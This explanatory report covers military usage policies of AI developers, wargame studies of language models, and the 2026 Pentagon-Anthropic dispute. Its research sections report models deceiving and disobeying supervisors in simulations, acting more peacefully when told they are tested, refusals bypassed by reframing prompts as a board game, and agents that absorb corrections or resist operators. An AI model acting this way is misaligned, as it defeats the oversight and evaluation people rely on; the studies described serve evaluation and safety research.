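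OpenAI said the old wording had left doubt about whether some useful work was allowed. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and a spokesperson told Army Technology it was unclear whether the word "military" ruled this out. OpenAI said in another statement that nobody, including armed forces, could use its technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

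Two critics found the limit too narrow. Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI had moved from a clear prohibition to "flexibility and compliance with the law". She thought the new standard did little for safety, because much of what armies do is lawful, including developing weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objected that a weapon cannot be separated from the command system that directs it. She thought OpenAI could now support that system and still say it was not involved with weapons. Her point applies to decision support in general, since a ban on developing or using weapons might not cover a program like Gospel.

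OpenAI later lengthened the wording of its weapons ban. Its *Usage policies* (2025), effective from 29 October, prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". But OpenAI may grant selected partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, as the 2026 version makes explicit, so the published text alone does not establish what a particular customer may do.

### Anthropic and Meta make exceptions

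Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to build a company centred on AI safety, kept its general bans but later allowed exceptions for governments. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred customers from using its model, Claude, to design, market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons, and barred businesses from using it for "battlefield management applications", with no exemption for governments.

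Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, allowed the company to agree different restrictions with selected government customers, to suit each one's "public mission and legal authorities", if it judged the safeguards adequate. The new policy also removed the word "utilize" from the list of things users could not do with weapons. This probably made little difference, since users still could not facilitate violence and Anthropic told governments that its restrictions on using weapons remained.

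Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns, or warn of military activities early enough for diplomats to prevent them. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2 under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework written with catastrophic risks in mind that matches safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities.

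Meta's position was different because its Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their numerical parameters and run them on their own computers. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited using the model for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir and eleven other partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI, a data company, was adapting it for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to combat than anything in Anthropic's exceptions.

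Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for using it ethically and lawfully, and he cited the principles of the Political Declaration. This was a rare direct link between a frontier developer and the voluntary rules that states adopted in 2023. Citing the Declaration was also convenient for Meta because it sets no rules for developers.

A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), the news prompted calls in Congress to restrict open-weight models. Meta's ban on military use had evidently failed to stop the Chinese researchers, but American agencies would have obeyed it, which makes a fair case for lifting it for them. *Meta's military push is as much about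 the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) argues that Meta also wanted to defend open models. Meta kept the ban in its 2025 licence for Llama 4, with American national security users still an exception.

### Palantir and Anduril

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and its customers could now use Claude inside that software to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and inform decisions in "time-sensitive situations". The companies said officials would keep their authority to decide. Palantir hosted the model in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, which can hold information classified up to "secret", and called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified systems. The exceptions of June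 2024 still applied, so agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but not to design or use weapons.

A month later, on 4 December, OpenAI went further by announcing a partnership with Anduril to improve systems that defend troops against drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence. According to the press release, which Soldier Systems reprinted as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance U.S. Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, the companies would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats. The models would quickly combine urgent information, reduce the load on operators and give them a clearer picture of the situation. The aim was to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time".

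This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in January that armed forces could not use its technology to use weapons or destroy property, because a drone is property and shooting one down usually takes a weapon. OpenAI could answer that its models would only inform the operator, or that bringing down an unmanned aircraft injures nobody. The first answer relies on the distinction Suchman had criticised. The second is stronger, but it holds only if the target is unmanned. The press release mentioned "legacy manned platforms" among the threats to American forces, although it limited the project to unmanned ones.

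### Google withdraws its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its whole list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It committed instead to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

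The old principles had also included that last phrase, as one of four prohibitions. Google gave up the idea that some products are off limits even when they are legal. The old pledge had already allowed it to sell the Pentagon software for office work or cybersecurity, but dropping the pledge mattered for software closer to the use of force, such as the drone-footage analysis Google had abandoned in 2018.

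### Claude Gov, the awards and GenAI.mil

In June 2025 Anthropic also announced Claude Gov, a set of models built specially for government agencies that handle classified information. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic expected agencies to use them for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning. The Pentagon had been using them through Anthropic's partners since March, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such agencies might want a separate model because the ordinary commercial version can refuse their prompts. According to the same order, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which used the commercial version in 2025.

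The largest contracts came that summer, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI received the first in June, and in July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced similar awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Musk had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2017. The Pentagon's notice for OpenAI's award covered prototypes for "warfighting" as well as administration, while OpenAI's announcement focused on healthcare for service members, procurement data and cyber defence.

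Anthropic's two-year agreement was meant to bring AI into use across the department. In its post on the agreement, Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was making Claude available to more than 10,000 staff, partly for research on nuclear deterrence.

The terms loosened as the contracts grew. In October 2025 a person familiar with Anthropic's plans described four changes to Axios, which published them in *Scoop* (2025). Customers such as the Pentagon would be able to:

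- conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, with a human in the loop, where until then they had used it for tasks like analysing cyber threats;
- have Claude make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it;
- generate military content, such as war games and training materials;
- try out possible future uses in isolated test environments.

The change from analysis to recommendation turns a research tool into a decision-support system, with the risk of automation bias. The District Court found that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

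| Developer | Date | Change | Limits that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Deleted the ban on "military and warfare" | No developing or using weapons, injuring people or destroying property |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence | No weapons, disinformation, censorship or malicious cyber operations |
| Meta | November 2024 | Opened Llama to US national security agencies and contractors | General licence still bars military use |
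| Google | February 2025 | Dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance | General commitment to human oversight, international law and human rights |
| Anthropic | By January 2026 | Let the Pentagon conduct offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's staff access to commercial models for everyday work. He said they could use it to do research, format documents "and even analyze video or imagery". Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform, seven years after Google's employees forced the company out of a project to analyse drone video. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed.

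### The companies' reasons

All the companies cited democracy in their justifications, and most also cited China. OpenAI and Anduril warned that the United States could lose its technological edge to adversaries "who don't share our commitment to freedom and democracy". Clegg argued that the world would probably settle on one open-source standard for AI, as it had with the operating system Linux, and that this standard should be American.

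This is a serious argument for supplying the Pentagon if one accepts that rivals will arm themselves with AI whatever American companies do, but it does not help anyone decide which military tasks a language model can do reliably. By Khlaaf's standard of evidence for a stated use, the 2024 announcements offered little. Meta, Palantir and Anduril published no test results for military tasks. The one performance figure came from Palantir's chief technology officer, who said that an American insurer had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He promised the government "this same asymmetric AI advantage", although insurers, unlike armed forces, do not usually face an enemy trying to deceive their software.

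The companies also hoped to influence how governments used AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Anduril partnership would help the national security community to "understand and responsibly use this technology". Anthropic called working with governments "essential to ensuring the world safely makes the transition toward transformative AI". In its later principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI acknowledged that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power, and said it wanted to help the institutions that oversee governments understand the technology.

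Through most of 2025 this seemed to be working for Anthropic. The Pentagon's security agency cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the department did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security problem. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that law enforcement agencies elsewhere in the administration were already complaining that the company's limits on surveillance got in their way.

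### The critics' reasons

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, noted that OpenAI's new wording could open a lucrative defence market. Suchman and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. The awards were small beside that investment, but they helped developers establish themselves with a very large customer. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government. A company can want the money and also believe its own arguments about democracy, so a commercial motive does not refute those arguments. It is a reason to check whether the company keeps to its limits when it would lose business by doing so.

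The more serious worry was about targeting. Language models make up facts and reproduce biases, and Khlaaf predicted in January 2024 that using them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. The Intercept acknowledged then that nothing OpenAI offered could plausibly kill anyone directly. Frontier models have since been used much closer to the selection of targets. Court filings in June 2026 showed that the Pentagon had used a government version of Grok in the Maven Smart System, the successor to the drone-footage project, during its war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system supported attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That figure covers the whole system, and the public does not know what Grok contributed or whether it made the strikes more or less accurate. Suchman was right about where the models would be used, but Khlaaf's prediction about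 civilian deaths remains untested.

The exceptions also made it harder for outsiders to know what Anthropic allowed. When OpenAI changed its public policy in 2024, a journalist could compare the two versions within days. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were in private contracts, and outsiders learned of them from an anonymous source and then from a lawsuit. The lawsuit arose from talks that began in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a condition that Hegseth extended to every AI contract in January 2026.

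## Testing language models in military roles, 2024 to 2026

Frontier developers opened their models to armed forces without publishing much evidence of how the models perform military tasks. Outside researchers have run tests since early 2024, mostly wargames in which a language model plays a national leader or advises one. How readily a model uses force depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the game, and many models answer the same question differently when asked twice. None of the experiments measured what an officer does with a model's advice.

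### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated games among eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same language model. Each game lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented a day. On every turn, each copy wrote out its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. It could also send messages. The researchers told the models in the prompts that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. They tested five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base) from three starting points: a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran ten games for each combination of model and starting point, 150 in all.

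"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear one. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over a game. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the four chat models, with its average score in the neutral scenario rising from 10 to 26. Models kept building up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took nuclear action, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. Because a game contained hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game in the neutral scenario.

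Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. The simulated countries had simple histories and conflicting goals, and other prompts might have produced calmer or more violent games. The researchers suggested that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how crises get worse than about how they end, but they did not test this.

Without human players for comparison, it was hard to tell whether the models were unusually aggressive or the game encouraged aggression. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the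 same game separately, each simulating whole teams and their discussions, with 80 games per set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were not closer to people. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon more for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices, and the simulated players hardly ever disagreed with each other.

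The experts leaned towards an American point of view, and people in a game only approximate leaders in a crisis. The experiment is still good evidence against replacing human players with these models, whatever its relevance to real wars.

In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested whether twelve newer models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, would disobey. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe the results in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. In simulations, models took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to, and disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. These results matter most for models with authority to act, since a planning assistant cannot launch a strike itself.

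### Why rare outcomes matter

A low failure rate can mislead anyone who plans to use a model often. In an invented example, a model has a 0.5% chance of recommending a serious escalation each time a military staff consults it, and the staff consults it 400 times. If the consultations are independent, the chance that none produces such a recommendation is 0.995^400, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%.

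Real decisions would hardly be independent. A staff would probably ask the same model many questions about the same crisis, and its earlier answers would shape later prompts, so whatever caused one bad recommendation would tend to cause more. In the extreme case, the chance of any escalation is only 0.5%, but if it happens, all 400 answers are wrong. The expected number of bad answers is still two. The 0.5% rate might also change if an enemy learned what triggers bad recommendations, or if a real crisis differed from the test.

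Low escalation rates also take a lot of testing to establish. To be 95% confident that a model escalates in fewer than 0.5% of decisions, a tester has to see about 600 independent decisions without an escalation. Ten games are far too few, even if each contains hundreds of actions, because actions within a game depend on each other.

### Frontier models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a much longer crisis simulation with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate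 accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action it had replaced.

| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

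In the last column, GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident. The model itself had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, both already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Claude's zero is weak evidence of restraint because the percentages imply only 14 appearances per model. A model that started such a war in one game out of ten, on average, would still have about a 23% chance of starting none in 14 games.

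No model used any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two. The briefings also influenced the style of play. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" who used unpredictability as a strategy, but the briefing had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable.

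In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised a country that could destroy an opponent who had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching a nuclear strike always guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each combination of three scenarios and four languages. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when it was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs when that was the only way to win, but never when the sides were level or it was ahead.

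When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries more associations with their victims, which is plausible but hard to check without the training data. Adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so a sentence that looks harmless can affect the result as much as the language does.

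The largest experiment is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, then changed the country and added sentences to raise the pressure, making 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers but threatened it in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

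All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap might reflect real differences in doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. They had no human answers for comparison, and they say that single multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use.

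GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, with very different results:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne | Lead a superpower through a crisis with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Lead a superpower through a crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on one move where launching guarantees victory | 93% to 100% of runs |
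| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon during a game but only one when answering a question. Even so, no single number describes how likely GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

### Telling a model about the test

A model may also behave differently because it is taking a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. He varied five facts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, to create 32 scenarios. Each model rated every scenario ten times with a plain prompt and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 ratings.

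The sentence lowered willingness in all 20 models, cutting the average from about 21 to 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 27 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the probability of success had the most influence on the ratings of 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the most influence on the ratings of 12, mainly because models gave less weight to success and public support rather than more to civilians.

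Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were faking. He tested one unusually blunt sentence, and the prompts gave little context. The result is still a serious problem for evaluators, because a reassuring score may partly measure how a model responds to an obvious test. His experiment included the newest models of any experiment described here, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but not those released that autumn.

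### Would a real staff get the same advice?

In most of these games, the model plays a leader or makes the final choice, often with orders to win. Armed forces say they will keep such roles for people, and military staff are more likely to ask a model to summarize intelligence reports or compare plans. The lists of options are also artificial. When Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and 39% of the others. On arms control, every model that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation, as a real adviser often would.

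A military system would also come with its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change the model's answers. None of these experiments gave a model's advice to human officers and compared their decisions with those of officers working without it. Officers might reject a reckless recommendation or accept it out of automation bias. The games are therefore not a basis for predicting how often AI advice would lead to escalation in a real crisis.

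These tests are more useful as evidence of unreliability. A model that changes its recommendation when someone repeats the question, adds a harmless-looking sentence or switches language is hard to trust on any subject, even if the scenario is unrealistic. An armed force could easily repeat such checks on its own system. Khlaaf's standard requires evidence for a stated use in a stated setting, so only tests on the finished system would count.

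### Safety training and refusals

The first wargames suggest that safety training helps. About 7% of the actions taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, were nuclear, while the ordinary GPT-4 never took nuclear action. In one game, the base model explained a nuclear attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison does not isolate safety training, because the base model was also worse at following instructions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had similar training to GPT-4 and still occasionally used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues also warned that users can apparently undo the training quite easily.

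Refusals depend on wording too. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, would not answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine answered once the prompt presented the decision as a move in a board game, so such refusals do little to stop a user who can rephrase the question.

A refusal can be a fault in a model used by an armed force, and *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts every refusal as a failure. The project, which received funding from the US Office of Naval Research, tests models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, training material on rules of engagement, and an ethics regulation. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks for the main legal constraint. The correct answer is the rule of proportionality, together with the duty to take feasible precautions.

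The researchers report that average accuracy for 20 models ranged from 81% for Mistral 7B to 95% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Scores tended to be lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Refusals were rare, and the highest rate was 1.7%, or nine questions. Words such as "engage" or "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals, and one model refused questions about the law of neutrality.

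These results are less informative than they seem. A model can answer the question about 15 civilians by reciting the rule, whereas a commander must use doubtful intelligence to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive for this target. Other questions, such as one about senior officers' financial disclosures, have little to do with combat. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions and models from the same families then answered them, although people checked every item. The team removed violent content before the test, so the refusal rates may understate how often a model would refuse a real request about an attack.

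Johns and colleagues are right that a refusal can do harm, for example when a soldier needs to know quickly how to treat a prisoner. But the soldier can see that the model has refused and can ask a lawyer, whereas a confident wrong answer gives no warning. Even the best models got about one question in 20 wrong. An armed force that removes refusals to make a model more useful should therefore check that the model still refuses when it should.

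### How a commander could lose control of an agent

The experiments so far concern what a model recommends or chooses. An AI agent goes further by making plans and carrying them out with software tools, sometimes for hours and together with other agents. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, describes six ways in which military agents could slip out of human control:

- Interpretive divergence: the agent understands an order differently from the commander who gave it. An enemy could bring this about by planting false intelligence, even though the order itself is genuine.
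- Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction but adjusts its plan so that its behaviour hardly changes.
- Belief resistance: the agent has gathered evidence that contradicts the operator and acts on its own assessment, which the operator cannot check in time.
- Commitment irreversibility: many small steps, each with permission, add up to something that nobody can undo.
- State divergence: during a long mission the operator's picture of the agent goes out of date, and new instructions no longer fit what it is doing.
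- Cascade severance: one compromised agent behaves strangely, the others react defensively and resist correction, and this makes them look compromised in turn.

Sahoo wrote the paper as a fellow of a programme for alignment researchers, and correction absorption is a military version of an old alignment problem, corrigibility, or whether an AI lets people correct it. Sahoo's proposal is to measure control continuously instead of asking whether there is a human in the loop. Each failure gets a measure from 0 to 1, and the lowest of the six becomes the overall score:

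control quality = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆).

Taking the minimum means that an agent that ignores corrections scores low even if communication with it is good. The measure for corrections starts from the actual change in behaviour divided by the change the operator intended.

In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.58, and the system limits all the drones to reversible actions until the commander resets the drone's beliefs.

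The list is useful because it gives testers specific failures to look for, whereas "human control" is too vague to test. The scoring needs more work. Sahoo invented the numbers, and the example does not quite follow its own formula. One of the six measures falls as the drones use up a fixed budget for irreversible actions, and it cannot rise unless someone increases the budget. It is at 0.71 late in the mission, yet the overall score, which should never exceed it, recovers to 0.86. The commander in the example is also right about the false target. If the drone had been right instead, for instance about civilians at the crossing, resetting its beliefs would have removed a warning.

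### What developers mean by "safety case"

In 2024, Khlaaf accused the AI safety field of being silent about war. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers and safety organisations have borrowed terms from safety engineering while dropping the assurance behind them.

Their argument starts with how engineers make dangerous technology acceptable. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate for a particular use. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risks but not decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. Engineers then work to a numerical threshold. On one common scale, a system at the lowest level of safety may fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to work, and a system at the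 highest level no more than 0.01%. Finally, a safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the system meets its threshold for a specific application in a defined environment.

Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case should show that a system meets one. Other frameworks include a promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but don't define the term or give an acceptable probability. "Red-teaming" has also changed meaning, from a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect it and respond, as in cybersecurity, to what in AI is usually prompting a model to produce harmful output. An official who knows the older meanings of these terms may assume that a model has passed tests that nobody has run.

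They also object to equating safety with alignment, because safety engineers must consider harm from a system's intended use as well. A targeting program could work exactly as its makers intend and still kill too many civilians.

Developers can reasonably reply that they write these frameworks before customers have chosen an application, so they cannot name a single use or failure rate. They instead need to know whether a general model has abilities dangerous enough to require safeguards. Language models also pose some new problems that engineers do not face when they certify a valve. The models Chupilkin tested, for example, became more peaceful when a prompt mentioned a test. Khlaaf and West themselves accept that systematic safety thinking can make tests of a model's capabilities more useful.

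This reply works for the release of a general model but not for its use in war. Once an armed force adopts a model for choosing targets, the application and setting are known, so someone can write a traditional safety case. A developer's evidence that the model will not help terrorists build a pathogen is irrelevant to that case, and a high score on a general benchmark adds little. If each ARMOR question counted as a demand on a safety system, the best models would reach only the lowest level on the engineers' scale, and the worst would fall below it.

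Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they accuse "AI safety" organisations in general of working to speed up military adoption. The Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative supported Lamparth's work, and he and his colleagues discouraged any real-world use of language models for such decisions. Rivera and colleagues also urged caution.

Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a fair objection to approving a model merely because it makes fewer mistakes than an analyst. But a commander still has to choose between a staff with the model and a staff without it, and so needs to know which makes worse mistakes.

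## The 2026 dispute over "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, so a developer cannot set limits of its own. Hegseth gave the order in his AI strategy memorandum, in a passage on the meaning of "responsible AI" headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The United States had been promoting the phrase "responsible AI" to other governments three years earlier. Anthropic would not accept the clause in full. By early March the government had declared the company a risk to national security, and in August and September two courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

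### The two limits

Much of the public record of the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her 27 August ruling. From December 2025 to March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

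Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote the existing rules. A better model could make the weapons argument obsolete, because that argument is about the product, but it would strengthen the surveillance argument, which is largely about the law.

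In a 15 January email, Amodei wrote that the proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so engineering caution was not its only motive.

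The two sides later disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for. Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. He had earlier described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin treated it as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations. Even on her reading, an officer who needed an exception during an operation would have had to wait for the company's answer.

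### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and would not give any vendor a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

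Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably, and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred an airline that flew troops from using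 Claude to answer customers' emails.

The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. A Just Security analysis had made the same point soon after the announcement, describing the designation as a narrow power to protect the most sensitive military systems. A writer for Lawfare, a site on national security law, accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a vendor's reliability but thought the designation exceeded the statute and Hegseth's own words might defeat it.

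The paperwork came after the announcement. On 2 March Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk Anthropic posed. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei's side new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

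Civilian agencies acted faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

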